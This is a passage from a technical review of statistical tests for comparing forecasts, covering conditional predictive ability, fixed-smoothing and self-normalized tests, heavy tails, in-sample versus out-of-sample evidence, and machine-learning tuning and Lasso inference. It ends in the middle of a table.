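Equal accuracy generally holds at only one window length, so Rossi and Inoue reverse their usual procedure for this test. They take the smallest absolute statistic over all the windows and reject only if it is significant.

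### Can the null hypothesis be true?

The null hypothesis of Giacomini and White's conditional test is that nothing known at the forecast origin helps predict which method will do better next. To test it, the researcher chooses some variables known at that date, often a constant and the latest loss differential, and multiplies each by the next loss differential. Under the null hypothesis, all these products have a mean of zero. A rejection suggests that the forecaster could use the variables to decide when to switch methods.

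Yinchu Zhu and Timmermann, in *Can Two Forecasts Have the Same Conditional Expected Accuracy?*, argue that the null hypothesis of equal conditional expected accuracy cannot be true under a rolling window. For many common types of time series, it fails even if there are no coefficients to estimate. They also show that the test of the unconditional version can have badly distorted size, and they propose an alternative.

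The difficulty is easy to see for squared-error loss. Let f and g be the two forecasts and m the true expected value of the next observation, given everything known at the time. The expected loss differential is

(m − f)² − (m − g)² = (g − f)·(2m − f − g)

This is zero only if the forecasts are identical or m is halfway between them. In the constant-mean example, m is always μ, but the midpoint between zero and the rolling average changes every month, so it equals μ only by chance.

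In *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Some Simulation Evidence* (2019), McCracken showed that some processes satisfy the hypothesis. Shin and Schor (2026) give an example based on his design in *ForeComp*, a paper on software for comparing forecasts. Each observation equals half the average of the previous R observations, plus noise. If the forecaster's window is also exactly R, the expected value is always halfway between zero and the rolling average.

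This answers the claim that the null can never hold, but it hardly makes the null plausible. McCracken himself uses a simple example in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability: Existence, Size, and Power* (2020) to show how unlikely the null is to hold. His simulations also suggest that the conditional test can have accurate size but typically has low power.

This does not make the test useless, since few null hypotheses in economics are exactly true. But if the methods almost certainly differ in some circumstances, a failure to reject mostly means that the data were not informative enough to show the difference. The unconditional hypothesis is more plausible because it requires the methods to be equally accurate only on average, but in the constant-mean example it still holds at just one window length.

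### Few forecasts and long horizons

In Diebold-Mariano and Giacomini-White tests, the loss differentials from rolling averages may be correlated over as many as R − 1 periods, even for one-step forecasts, because consecutive averages share all but one of their observations. In his 2019 simulations, McCracken found that the test sometimes needs a very large bandwidth (the number of lags over which the standard error allows for correlation). He also advised against using the fixed scheme with these tests.

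A large initial share makes this harder because it leaves few forecasts for estimating the correlations. With the 419 months from March 1973 to January 2008, an initial share of 0.82 leaves only 75 forecasts. At a 12-month horizon, these cover little more than six non-overlapping 12-month periods.

The quantity to estimate is the long-run variance of the loss differential,

γ₀ + 2·(γ₁ + γ₂ + …)

where γ_j is the covariance between differentials j periods apart. Diebold and Mariano's original method stops at lag h − 1 for forecasts h periods ahead, because ideal forecasts have errors that are uncorrelated beyond that point. With a few dozen forecasts, the estimates of these covariances are poor, and the estimated variance can even be negative. The Newey-West method prevents negative values by giving longer lags less weight.

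Fixed-smoothing methods use a large bandwidth and raise the critical value to reflect the noise this adds to the standard error. One common choice is a bandwidth of 1.3·√P, rounded up. With b equal to the bandwidth divided by P, the critical value for a two-sided 5% test is approximately

1.96 + 2.97·b + 0.42·b² − 0.53·b³

With 75 forecasts, the bandwidth is 12 and the critical value is 2.44. With 1,000 forecasts, it is 2.09.

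Shin and Schor compared these methods in simulations of a zero forecast and a rolling average that were equally accurate on average. The table gives rejection rates for a nominal 5% test with 75 forecasts:

| | 1 period ahead | 3 periods | 12 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Diebold-Mariano | 4.7% | 6.1% | 16.0% |
| With a small-sample correction | 4.2% | 4.8% | 10.8% |
| Newey-West, normal critical values | 5.9% | 8.7% | 12.7% |
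| Larger bandwidth, normal critical values | 9.9% | 10.6% | 11.8% |
| Larger bandwidth, fixed-smoothing critical values | 4.4% | 4.5% | 5.2% |

A larger bandwidth works only in combination with the higher critical values. Alone, it makes the test worse at short horizons. No choice of standard error can make up for having too few forecasts. With all tests adjusted to the same size, the fixed-smoothing test in the smaller sample detected that one method really was better only 13% of the time for one-period forecasts and 7% for 12-period forecasts. With 1,000 forecasts, it did so 81% and 63% of the time.

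The choice of test method can change the conclusion in real data. Shin and Schor compared forecasts of current-quarter US output growth from a survey of professional forecasters with a no-change forecast, using 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original Diebold-Mariano statistic was 2.79, significant at normal critical values, but the fixed-smoothing statistic was 2.26, below its critical value of 2.64. The fixed-smoothing test rejected equal accuracy only with a bandwidth of three or less. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the fixed-smoothing result when the methods disagree, and plotting how the conclusion changes with the bandwidth.

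### Self-normalized tests

Chen and Lai avoid choosing a bandwidth altogether. Let Z_t be the loss differential multiplied by a variable known at the forecast origin, and let Z̄ be its average over the P forecasts. The researcher subtracts Z̄ from each value and adds up the results one date at a time. If G is the difference between the highest and lowest of these running totals, divided by √P, the test statistic is

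Q = P·Z̄²/G²

When the Z_t are positively correlated over time, both √P·Z̄ and G vary more, by the same factor in large samples, so the unknown long-run variance cancels out. The 5% critical value is 3.07, compared with 3.84 for a squared standard normal variable. A similar test handles several variables at once.

In simulations of two-period forecasts with a highly persistent predictor, the version with two variables rejected a true null hypothesis 5.8% of the time with 50 forecasts. The single-variable version was less reliable in small samples, rejecting it 10.1% of the time with 50 forecasts. The usual conditional test with a Newey-West standard error rejected it 16.3% of the time with 50 forecasts and still 11.6% with 400.

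Chen and Lai write that the distortions of the usual tests tend to increase with the forecast horizon, but their results do not show this clearly. With 50 forecasts and the same predictor, the usual conditional test rejected less often for three-period forecasts (11.8%) than for two-period ones. They did not simulate longer horizons, so it is unclear how well the new tests would work for forecasts a year ahead.

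### Heavy tails

All these methods assume that the loss differential has a finite variance. Financial data may violate this assumption because extreme values are too common. The probability of a value larger than x falls roughly in proportion to 1/x^κ, where κ is the tail index. If κ is below 2, the variance is infinite. Squaring a forecast error halves its tail index, so errors with an index of 3, a common estimate for stock returns, produce squared errors with an index of 1.5.

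Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, show that the Diebold-Mariano statistic is then not normally distributed, even in very large samples. In their simulations, a nominal 5% test rejected a true null hypothesis up to about 70% of the time. A rejection rate this high requires both very heavy tails and strong asymmetry, with 90% of the largest shocks in the same direction.

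| Tail index | Symmetric, P = 1,000 | Asymmetric, P = 1,000 | Asymmetric, P = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 4.9% | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| 1.3 | 6.1% | 35.2% | 33.0% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 18.0% | 16.3% |
| 1.9 | 7.6% | 8.0% | 6.0% |

Asymmetry matters because one method may usually do slightly better but occasionally fail badly. Most samples contain too few of these failures, so the method looks better than it is. They also understate the variance, so the difference looks significant. Unlike the problems with long-run variances, this one does not go away with more forecasts, so starting the evaluation earlier would not solve it.

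Frederiksen and colleagues instead calculate the test statistic for every block of about 1.5·√P consecutive loss differentials and use the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the results as critical values. This subsampling method does not require an estimate of the tail index. With asymmetric tails and a tail index of 1.5, it reduced the rejection rate from 18.0% to 8.3% with 1,000 forecasts, and from 16.3% to 4.9% with 100,000. At an index of 1.1, the test still rejected 50% of the time with 1,000 forecasts.

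They applied both tests to forecasts of the risk of large daily moves in the exchange rate of the South Korean won against the US dollar. Ten methods used data from the 1990s to set their parameters and then forecast a threshold that the daily return should fall below on 5% of days. The evaluation covered 6,333 days from 2000 to 2025, so ρ was about 0.26. One method, based on a model of changing volatility, was significantly better than each of the other nine under the Diebold-Mariano test.

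With the subsampled critical values, the volatility model's advantage over the three simplest methods, which used rolling windows of 125, 250 and 500 days, was no longer significant. For the comparison with the 500-day window, the loss differentials had an estimated tail index of about 1.5, and 86% of the largest differentials favored the volatility model. The model still had the lower average loss in all three comparisons, but much of its advantage over the 500-day window may have come from a few extreme days.

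## Advertising and consumption: whether to hold data out

The tests in the previous sections evaluate models by their forecasts of data held back from estimation. A researcher who only wants to know whether one variable helps predict another can do something simpler, which is to fit the model to the whole sample and test the variable's coefficient. Economists have argued for more than forty years about which kind of evidence deserves more weight. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) made an early and influential case for holding data out.

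### Does advertising predict consumption?

Ashley and colleagues asked whether changes in total advertising affect consumer spending. The two tend to rise and fall together, but firms often set advertising budgets according to sales, so causation could run in either direction. The study used Clive Granger's 1969 definition of causality, under which advertising causes consumption if past advertising improves forecasts of consumption that already use past consumption.

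The data covered the United States for the 80 quarters from 1956 to 1975. Ashley and colleagues used the first 60 quarters to choose and estimate their models and the last 20 to test them, so ρ was 0.75. They thought fewer than 60 observations would be too few to specify a model. They used the fixed scheme, estimating the coefficients only once. In a footnote, they mention that re-estimating the models each quarter would have been more expensive.

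For each series, they compared a model based on its own past with one that also included the other series:

| Series to forecast | Model | Error variance, first 60 quarters (× 10⁶) | MSFE, last 20 quarters (× 10⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption | Own past only | 268 | 234 |
| Consumption | With advertising | 263 | 222 |
| Advertising | Own past only | 454 | 722 |
| Advertising | With consumption | 416 | 533 |

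Past consumption reduced the MSFE for advertising by 26%, while past advertising reduced the MSFE for consumption by only 5%. Ashley and colleagues concluded that consumption affects advertising, and found no significant evidence of the reverse.

The Diebold-Mariano test did not yet exist, so they devised their own. The difference between two MSFEs equals the covariance between e₁ − e₂ and e₁ + e₂, plus the difference between the squared average errors. They therefore regressed e₁ − e₂ on a constant and on the deviation of e₁ + e₂ from its mean, and tested whether both coefficients were zero. For advertising, the p-value was at most 0.092, which they called "hardly overwhelming evidence".

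The 26% improvement may not all be due to consumption. The larger advertising model also used different lags of advertising from the smaller one, so the two models were not nested. The evaluation sample was also short, and Ashley and colleagues wrote that they would probably divide the data more evenly if they repeated the study.

### The argument for a separate test sample

Their first reason for holding data out was that causality is defined in terms of forecasts. A model that fits past data better would have given better forecasts at the time only if the forecaster had already known its coefficients.

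The second reason was that researchers usually find their model by searching. Ashley and colleagues began with six series, examined correlations at many lags, replaced the consumption data when some of the correlations looked like artefacts of seasonal adjustment, and dropped insignificant terms. An ordinary t-test assumes that the researcher chose the model before seeing the data. After a search like this, its p-value is too low by an unknown amount, but data not used in the search can still provide a fair test.

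One of their own models illustrates the danger. It used advertising from three, four and five quarters earlier to predict the part of consumption that past consumption did not explain. The advertising terms reduced the error variance by 13% in the first 60 quarters but raised the MSFE by 11% in the last 20.

However, they did not keep the last 20 quarters entirely separate. They had estimates of the same benchmark model for consumption from two methods, and preferred the one with the lower MSFE in those quarters. With the other as the benchmark, adding advertising would have appeared to reduce the MSFE by 15% instead of 5%. Their choice made the test stricter, but a researcher who wanted to find an effect could have chosen the other estimate.

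### Are in-sample tests less reliable?

Inoue and Kilian (2002), in *In-Sample or Out-of-Sample Tests of Predictability*, argue that in-sample evidence is not inherently less trustworthy than out-of-sample evidence. They call a test unreliable if it rejects a true null hypothesis more often than its nominal level. Adding useless variables always improves the in-sample fit, but the critical values of t-tests and F-tests already allow for this. If a researcher compares two models chosen in advance, using the correct critical values, in-sample and out-of-sample tests are equally reliable in large samples.

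Searching over predictors makes both in-sample and out-of-sample tests unreliable. After a recursive comparison, the researcher knows how well each model forecast the evaluation sample and can try another predictor if the result disappoints. As with split mining, this can happen without any single researcher doing it deliberately. Inoue and Kilian therefore recommend adjusting the critical values of both kinds of test for the search. Power is then the main reason to prefer one over the other.

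They compared power by simulating the tests' large-sample distributions 20,000 times for each case. The larger model contained a constant and one persistent predictor with a true coefficient of c/√T, with c ranging from 0.5 to 5. The initial share ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and all tests used a 10% level. The out-of-sample tests were MSE-F and an encompassing test, each under the fixed and recursive schemes. The full-sample F-test had higher power than all of them for every initial share and coefficient. A one-sided t-test had even higher power because it uses the coefficient sign predicted by economic theory.

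In the constant-mean example, with a true mean three standard errors from zero and tests at the 5% level, MSE-F has 77% power when ρ = 0.2 and less when forecasting starts later. On the full sample, a two-sided t-test has 85% power and a one-sided t-test has 91%.

Inoue and Kilian then allowed for a search over two independent predictors, one of them useless. Each test used the larger of the two statistics, with critical values adjusted for the search. The one-sided t-test still had the highest power in every case, and the F-test still had more power than the out-of-sample tests under the fixed scheme. But the recursive tests had more power than the F-test for some initial shares and coefficients, and less for others. The advantage of in-sample tests is therefore less general after a search, unless theory predicts the coefficient's sign.

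In the advertising study, the in-sample evidence points in the same direction as the forecasts. In the first 60 quarters, past advertising had a t-statistic of about −1.6 in the consumption model, which is not significant. The previous quarter's consumption had a t-statistic of about 3.0 in the advertising model, which is much stronger evidence than the forecasts' p-value of 0.092. The difference could be due to the low power of a test with only 20 forecasts, or to a search for a model that inflated the t-statistic. These results alone don't show which explanation is right.

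### A difference between two Wald statistics

Part of the power loss has a simple explanation. A Wald statistic measures how far a set of estimated coefficients is from zero relative to their sampling error, and for one coefficient it is the squared t-statistic. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, prove that for nested models estimated recursively by least squares, in large samples,

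MSE-F ≈ W_T − W_R + k·log ρ

Here W_T is the Wald statistic for the k extra coefficients in the full sample, and W_R is the same statistic for the first R observations. The formula generalises the algebra for the constant-mean example and, in this form, requires constant error variance.

The approximation works well in samples of ordinary size. In simulations with 200 observations, the two sides had correlations of 0.93 to 0.98. A researcher can therefore replace a long series of recursive regressions with one regression on the full sample and one on the first R observations. For models that are not nested, the formula uses two statistics for each model, one from each of these samples.

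A full-sample test uses W_T alone, which avoids the loss of power from subtracting the early evidence. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that raising ρ from 0.25 to 0.75 reduces power as much as discarding 42% of the sample. They see little reason to hold data out when testing whether the extra coefficients are zero. The full-sample test is also easier to adapt to changing error variance.

But the subtraction also makes MSE-F depend on timing. Suppose that in the constant-mean example, with T = 200 and ρ = 0.5, the mean is 0.4σ in one half of the sample and zero in the other. Ignoring sampling error, the full-sample t-statistic is 2.83 whichever half has the non-zero mean, so W_T is 8. If the mean is non-zero only in the first half, W_R is 16 and MSE-F is about −8. If it is non-zero only in the second half, W_R is zero and MSE-F is about 7. The full-sample test gives the same result in both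 cases, but the estimated mean would have improved the forecasts only in the second.

### Diebold's objection to comparing models

Diebold argues more broadly against using out-of-sample tests to choose between models. He and Mariano designed their test to compare forecasts. A researcher who has the models and all the data can compare the models directly. Diebold admits that he and Mariano were partly responsible for the confusion, since their concluding remarks briefly suggested using the test to compare models.

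His main point is that the best available procedures use the full sample:

- For two nested linear models with normal errors, the F-test is the most powerful test if the larger model is correct. (Strictly, this applies to tests that do not favour any particular direction for the coefficients.)
- A Bayesian compares the probability of all the observed data under each model, multiplied by the model's prior probability.
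- For many models, information criteria correct the full-sample fit for the number of coefficients.

Choosing the model with the lowest recursive MSFE can be consistent. BIC is also consistent, is easier to compute, and should do better in small samples because it uses all the data. Diebold also notes that holding data out makes split mining possible. For a formal comparison, he suggests using AIC with Quang Vuong's test of whether two models approximate the true process equally well.

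However, these optimality results require assumptions. The F-test is best if the larger model is correct throughout the sample, but a researcher worried about instability doubts that it is.

Even a comparison of forecasts can mislead if the loss differential violates the test's assumptions. McCracken (2020), in *Diverging Tests of Equal Predictive Ability*, gives a counterexample to claims by Giacomini and White and by Diebold that the test statistic is normal in large samples. In it, the null hypothesis is true but the statistic grows without limit.

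This can happen under the fixed scheme. Suppose μ is σ/√R, so that the zero forecast and the average of the first R observations are equally accurate on average across samples. In any one sample, the estimated average never changes, so one of the two forecasts almost always has a lower expected loss at every later date. The difference becomes more significant as the researcher adds forecasts.

### Is out-of-sample evidence harder to manipulate?

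The first reply to Diebold is that a search through many models is less likely to produce a false positive out-of-sample than in-sample. Diebold, reporting an argument by Peter Hansen in 2013, called this "potentially a very big deal". In *Comment*, their response to Diebold's paper, Hansen and Timmermann measure the effect with 50 observations and a true benchmark, so every predictor is useless.

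On average, adding k useless predictors reduces the sum of squared errors by kσ² in-sample but raises it by kσ² when the coefficients are estimated from a separate sample of the same size. Hansen and Timmermann searched for the best model with k predictors from a larger pool and counted how often it beat the benchmark by more than the 5% critical value for a single in-sample test. With 25 predictors in the pool, it did so more than 70% of the time in-sample. Out-of-sample, the rate for models with four predictors reached 5% only when the pool held 20 predictors, which allow 4,845 different models.

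The comparison overstates the case for out-of-sample tests, because the same critical value makes them much stricter. With one useless predictor and no search, an in-sample test rejects 5% of the time and the out-of-sample comparison about 0.6%. A researcher could get the same protection in-sample by requiring a t-statistic above 2.7 instead of 1.96. If the true coefficient is three standard errors from zero in each of the two samples, a t-test on the combined sample with this threshold has 94% power, against 76% for the out-of-sample comparison. Hansen and Timmermann acknowledge that the protection weakens if the researcher compensates larger models for their estimation error, as the Clark-West test does.

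Another advantage of holding data out is that the researcher does not need to know how extensive the search was. Clark (2000), in *Can Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons Help Prevent Overfitting?*, tested this in simulations. He started with a regression on one lag of the series and up to 20 useless predictors, then repeatedly dropped the least significant predictor until all the remaining ones were significant. If any survived, he compared recursive forecasts from the selected model with those from a one-lag autoregression.

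With ten candidates and a 10% significance level for the search, at least one useless predictor survived in about 70% of the samples. The table shows how often 5% out-of-sample tests then wrongly confirmed that the surviving predictors were useful, with R = 100:

| Test | Search on first R only, P = 20 | Search on first R only, P = 100 | Search on all data, P = 20 | Search on all data, P = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
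| Equal MSFE, F-type (MSE-F) | 11.9% | 4.8% | 40.6% | 51.9% |
| Equal MSFE, t-type | 4.6% | 2.0% | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| Encompassing, F-type | 20.2% | 15.4% | 50.6% | 64.4% |
| Encompassing, t-type | 8.1% | 6.8% | 30.3% | 53.8% |

If the search used only the first R observations, the t-type tests' rejection rates stayed fairly close to 5%, although the F-type encompassing test rejected far too often. If the search used all the data, none of the tests gave much protection, and a longer evaluation sample reduced it further. Clark notes that many researchers nevertheless choose a model on the full sample and then "test" it on the last part.

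Clark obtained similar results with an artificial series and 19 real US macroeconomic series as candidates. The search found a spurious predictor in 87% of the samples. Later tests on data the search had not used confirmed a spurious predictor in 4% to 14% of those cases.

The simulations also support recursive forecasts over re-estimating the chosen model on the held-out data alone, another approach that Ashley and colleagues considered. The comparison used five candidates, a 5% search level and 20 held-out observations. When the search had found the correct model, an F-test on the held-out observations detected a real predictor 17% of the time. MSE-F detected one more often, 46% of the time, because its forecasts also use the coefficients estimated from the earlier data.

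Clark found that a rule Michael Lovell proposed in 1983 also kept false positives close to the intended rate, without holding data out. The rule divides the significance level by the number of candidates, so a 5% test with ten candidates requires a p-value below 0.005 for each. To apply it, the researcher must count the candidates honestly. Holding data out instead requires that nobody has used the held-out sample to choose the model, which is hard to ensure with well-known US data because earlier studies have already shown which variables forecast well in most periods. Data published after the researcher has chosen the model provide the cleanest test.

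### Forecast accuracy and unstable relationships

Another reply is that predictors with real predictive content do not always improve forecasts, as earlier examples showed. This problem is greatest in models with many predictors. *Out-of-sample comparisons of overfit models* (2014) studies regressions in which the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of observations, so estimation error does not disappear as the sample grows. It concludes that an out-of-sample test can evaluate hypotheses about the future accuracy of such models, but standard full-sample tests cannot.

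For example, suppose that 40 independent predictors together explain 10% of the variance of a series and the researcher has 200 observations. If the noise has variance one, ignoring the predictors gives an expected squared forecast error of 1.11, while estimating all 40 coefficients raises it to about 1.25. More often than not, a full-sample F-test would correctly reject the hypothesis that the predictors are useless, but a forecaster who used them would have an expected squared error about 13% higher than one who ignored them.

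This is a good argument against relying on an F-test, but not against using the full sample. AIC would usually choose the smaller model here, because the larger model would have to improve the fit by more than 80 on AIC's scale to justify its 40 coefficients, and would improve it by about 66 on average. The example therefore doesn't undermine Diebold's case for information criteria, provided that the relationships are stable.

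If they are not, the timing of a model's success matters. Hansen and Timmermann argue that recursive forecasts can show when a method worked and when it failed, using only the data available at each date. Diebold agrees that this is a legitimate use, and cites evidence from Rapach, Strauss and Zhou that stock returns were predictable in recessions but not in expansions. In the 2012 abstract of his paper, Diebold largely rejected the idea that out-of-sample analysis is even a "good" protection against overfitting. He was slightly more cautious in the published 2015 abstract, rejecting only the idea that it is necessarily a good one.

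When a relationship holds for only part of the sample, a full-sample F-test can detect it while an out-of-sample test may miss it, as the exchange-rate section explained. Inoue and Kilian mention an exception in which a coefficient switches from −b to b exactly halfway through the sample, so the two halves cancel out and the F-test has no power. But the Wald formula implies that MSE-F would also fail under the recursive scheme, because W_T is close to zero and subtracting W_R can only lower the statistic. A short rolling window would adapt to the new sign.

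The better test therefore depends on the purpose. An economist asking whether advertising ever affected consumption would want the test that detects a temporary effect. A company deciding whether to use advertising data in next quarter's sales forecast would care more about whether the effect still exists and whether there is enough data to estimate it.

### Data as first published

Diebold stresses that a recursive comparison must use the vintages of data available at the time of each forecast to show what a forecaster would have achieved, but observes that researchers rarely do this when comparing models. The choice of vintage matters a great deal for most macroeconomic data, but makes no difference for series that nobody revises, such as many financial prices.

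The advertising study shows how later information can enter the data even when the researcher splits the sample correctly. Ashley and colleagues used data that a forecaster in 1971 could not have had. They took their seasonally adjusted consumption series from publications of early 1976, after the evaluation sample ended. They rescaled the quarterly advertising figures to match annual totals, so a first-quarter figure could depend on spending later that year. The seasonal adjustment of advertising also used later as well as earlier observations for most quarters.

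Ashley and colleagues expected the seasonal adjustment to make advertising look more useful for predicting consumption than it was. Since they found no significant effect of advertising on consumption, this bias probably does not undermine their conclusion. It would matter more in a study that reported a successful forecast.

With revised data, the researcher needs to select the lags and estimate the coefficients on the vintage available at each forecast origin. The most recent observation may be missing because the statistical agency has not yet published it. The researcher must also decide in advance whether to compare the forecasts with the first published figure or a later revision, since the ranking of the models may depend on this choice. Revisions also complicate the tests, because the observations used for estimation and those used to score the forecasts may come from different vintages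 and have different statistical properties.

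## Machine-learning forecasts of US data: tuning and testing

Machine-learning models have settings that can only be chosen by trial, which gives researchers another reason to hold data out. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, an October 2025 study, illustrates this with neural networks, which pass the predictors through layers of weighted sums and simple nonlinear functions. It forecasts the monthly change in the US unemployment rate from 130 economic and financial series that begin in February 1960.

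The researchers re-estimated the coefficients every month on an expanding window. They chose each model's architecture and settings using the forecasts from 1980 to 1999, the validation period, and kept them fixed for the test on 2000 to 2024. They used revised data and ignored publication delays.

### Forecasting the risk of higher unemployment

The study forecasts seven quantiles instead of a single value. For example, the change in unemployment should stay below the 95% quantile in 95% of months, so this quantile measures the risk of a sharp rise. The researchers trained and scored the forecasts with the pinball loss. For an outcome y and a forecast q of quantile τ, the loss is

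τ·(y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − τ)·(q − y) if y is below q

At τ = 0.95, the loss from a forecast that is too low is 19 times the loss from one that is too high by the same amount.

The networks had zero, one or two hidden layers, with two, four or eight units in each. A penalty on the squared weights shrank them towards zero. With 40 penalty levels and three nonlinear functions, there were 760 combinations for each quantile, assuming that both layers in a two-layer network had the same design. The researchers summarised the combinations with a complexity index and compared eleven levels of it. The index runs from zero for a constant forecast to one for a model without a penalty.

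The benchmark was the quantile of all past changes in unemployment, recalculated every month. It has no lags to select, so the study does not use BIC. The benchmark is weak because the predictors include labour market series, so a model might beat it just by picking up the persistence of unemployment.

The table gives the reduction in loss relative to the benchmark, using the complexity with the lowest validation loss for each quantile. The linear model is a network without nonlinear functions, tuned in the same way.

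| Quantile | 5% | 25% | 75% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, validation | 1.5% | 5.5% | 15.2% | 19.5% | 19.9% |
| Network, test | 0.1% | 1.8% | 11.8% | 25.1% | 17.4% |
| Linear model, validation | 1.5% | 6.9% | 14.7% | 20.1% | 22.6% |
| Linear model, test | 7.5% | 1.9% | 12.4% | 21.5% | 28.2% |

The predictors mainly improved forecasts of the risk of rising unemployment, and the linear model did at least as well as the network at most quantiles. The penalty mattered much more than nonlinearity. Without the penalty, the network's test loss was 30% higher than the benchmark's at the 95% quantile and 50% higher at the median.

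The evidence for the gains is moderate. In the test period, the network's improvement was 2.1 standard errors from zero at the 95% quantile and 1.3 at the 75% quantile. Only about 15 of the 300 test months should exceed the 95% quantile, so a few bad months strongly influence the result.

### A validation period in place of BIC

BIC is unsuitable for these networks because it counts every coefficient in full, however strongly the regularization penalty shrinks it. A network with two layers of eight units has 1,129 coefficients, but only 240 months of data were available at the first forecast origin. A validation period measures forecast accuracy directly, using whatever loss function the researcher chooses.

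Of the 779 months of data, 240 came before the first forecast, 239 were used for validation and 300 for testing. (One passage of the study gives January 2024 as the end of the data, which would leave 289 test months.) Forecasting started at ρ = 0.31, but the forecasts that provide a fair test started after 61% of the data. A longer validation period makes the choice of settings more reliable but leaves fewer forecasts for the test. Choosing the boundary between validation and testing also gives researchers another opportunity for split mining.

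Validation usually penalizes extra parameters less than BIC does. Choosing by lowest validation loss is the same kind of rule as choosing between AR and ARMA models by their forecast record. In the study, validation started halfway through the 479 months before the test. For nested least-squares models, this split would imply a hidden penalty of 2.39 per parameter, compared with log 479, or 6.17, under BIC.

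The settings can also overfit the validation period, because the best of many noisy results is partly lucky. Suppose ten settings are no better than the benchmark and their validation losses have independent errors of 7%, about the standard error for the simplest network at the 95% quantile. The best of them would then appear to beat the benchmark by 11% on average. In practice, different settings produce forecasts similar to one another, so the bias is smaller, but it never disappears. *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning* therefore treats only the test results as genuine out-of-sample evidence.

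The results here show little sign of serious overfitting. The network's gains were smaller in the test period at four of the five quantiles in the table, but the linear model's gains were larger at three. Comparing only eleven levels of complexity probably helped limit overfitting.

BIC can also choose a new lag order at every origin, whereas the study kept the same settings for 25 years. The optimal amount of shrinkage may change over that time. The researchers added a fixed penalty to the sum of the losses, so the penalty's weight per observation fell by 38% between the first and last test forecasts. This let the models become somewhat more flexible as the data accumulated, but the researchers did not check whether a different setting had become better.

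Validation should normally preserve the order of the data. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, compared ordered splits with cross-validation, which fits a model to all but one part of the data, including later observations, and tests it on the part left out. Cross-validation worked for stationary series, but in tests on 62 real series, ordered splits estimated future loss most accurately when the series were not stationary.

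### A benchmark with less tuning

The linear results also show that comparing a tuned model with an untuned one can mislead. At the 95% quantile, the tuned network's test loss was 15% higher than the tuned linear model's, but 36% lower than that of the linear model without a penalty. A researcher who saw only the second comparison might have concluded that nonlinearity improved the forecasts.

The same problem arises if a researcher searches through hundreds of networks but uses BIC on a short sample to select the benchmark's lags, because the network could forecast better by making up for lags the benchmark omits. It would be fairer to select the benchmark's lag order and penalty using the same validation forecasts and loss function used to select the network.

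### Estimators that learn slowly

After tuning, the researcher still has to test whether the difference in loss could be due to chance. The usual theory assumes that the estimated coefficients quickly approach their best values. In a regression with k coefficients, estimation adds about kσ²/R to the MSFE. The tests multiply average losses by √P, so this term becomes kσ²·√P/R, which approaches zero as the sample grows at a fixed ρ. Many machine-learning estimators converge too slowly for the corresponding term to vanish.

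In *Extending the Scope of Inference About Predictive Ability to Machine Learning Methods*, Escanciano and Parra (2024) study this problem for the Lasso, a regression that penalizes the absolute values of the coefficients. The penalty sets many coefficients to zero, so the Lasso can handle more predictors than observations. They assume the fixed scheme and ask whether the average test loss is a good estimate of the loss with the best coefficients.

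Let r² be the average squared gap between the Lasso's forecasts and those with the best coefficients. In a simple example with normal errors, estimation changes the scaled average loss by a normal amount with mean √P·r² and variance 4σ²·r². The variance disappears as the forecasts improve, but the mean may not. Without strong assumptions, r² falls only in proportion to √(log K / R), where K is the number of predictors. The mean is then proportional to

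√[log K · (1−ρ)/ρ]

Adding data at the same ρ does not reduce this bias, and adding predictors as the sample grows increases it. Raising ρ from 0.5 to 0.8 halves the bias.

Escanciano and Parra show that standard inference works for Lasso-type methods under two main conditions, provided that P/R does not grow without limit:

- **A zero-mean score.** Small errors in the coefficients must have no first-order effect on the expected evaluation loss. This generally holds if the researcher trains and evaluates the model with the same smooth loss.
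- **Fast learning.** The quantity (s/λ)·log K/√R must approach zero, where s is the number of predictors that matter and λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the predictors' covariance matrix. λ is close to zero if some predictors are almost combinations of others.

With 6,000 unrelated predictors, each with variance one, and R = 3,000, the quantity is 0.8 if five predictors matter and 8 if fifty do. Macroeconomic series tend to move together and many contain a little information, so the second condition is hard to defend for data like the 130 US series. This is partly why the October 2025 study chose a penalty that shrinks all the weights instead of setting some to zero.

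The table shows how often nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true expected loss in Escanciano and Parra's simulations, which had as many predictors as observations:

| | T = 1,000 | T = 2,000 | T = 6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five predictors matter** | | | |
| ρ = 0.5 | 75.8% | 83.6% | 89.6% |
| ρ = 0.8 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| **Number that matter rises from 5 to 50** | | | |
| ρ = 0.5 | 75.4% | 8.6% | 0.2% |
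| ρ = 0.8 | 93.0% | 78.4% | 37.4% |
| **Predictors nearly identical** | | | |
| ρ = 0.5 | 46.6% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| ρ = 0.8 | 82.4% | 64.2% | 16.8% |

Escanciano and Parra therefore recommend an evaluation sample that is small relative to the estimation sample. This conflicts with the constant-mean example, where a higher ρ reduced power, but the critical values in that example already accounted for estimation error. Standard intervals for the Lasso do not account for it, so the researcher has to keep the error small by using more data for estimation. Re-estimating recursively should reduce the problem, but Escanciano and Parra prove their results only for the fixed scheme.

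These intervals are wrong only at the population level. For a forecaster, the higher loss of a slow-learning Lasso is a real disadvantage.

### Training for one loss and judging by another

The zero-mean condition fails when researchers train a model to minimise one loss and judge it by another. They might estimate return forecasts by least squares and then compare them by trading profits, or train a model on all months but score it only in recessions. Escanciano and Parra suggest that this mismatch may help explain why machine-learning methods did worse than simple statistical ones in a 2018 comparison by Spyros Makridakis and colleagues, which used a percentage error measure.

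Quaini (2026), in *Orthogonal inference for machine learning forecasts*, shows how this mismatch can create false evidence of superiority and proposes a correction. One of his examples concerns the probability f of an event, where y is one if the event happens and zero otherwise. The models minimise the squared error (y − f)², but the researcher judges them by a loss that gives more weight to the event:

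(1 + 4y)·(y − f)²

Suppose that the true probability is 0.20. The table gives the expected losses for three estimates:

| Estimated probability | Squared error | Weighted loss | Corrected weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.1604 | 0.698 | 0.6747 |
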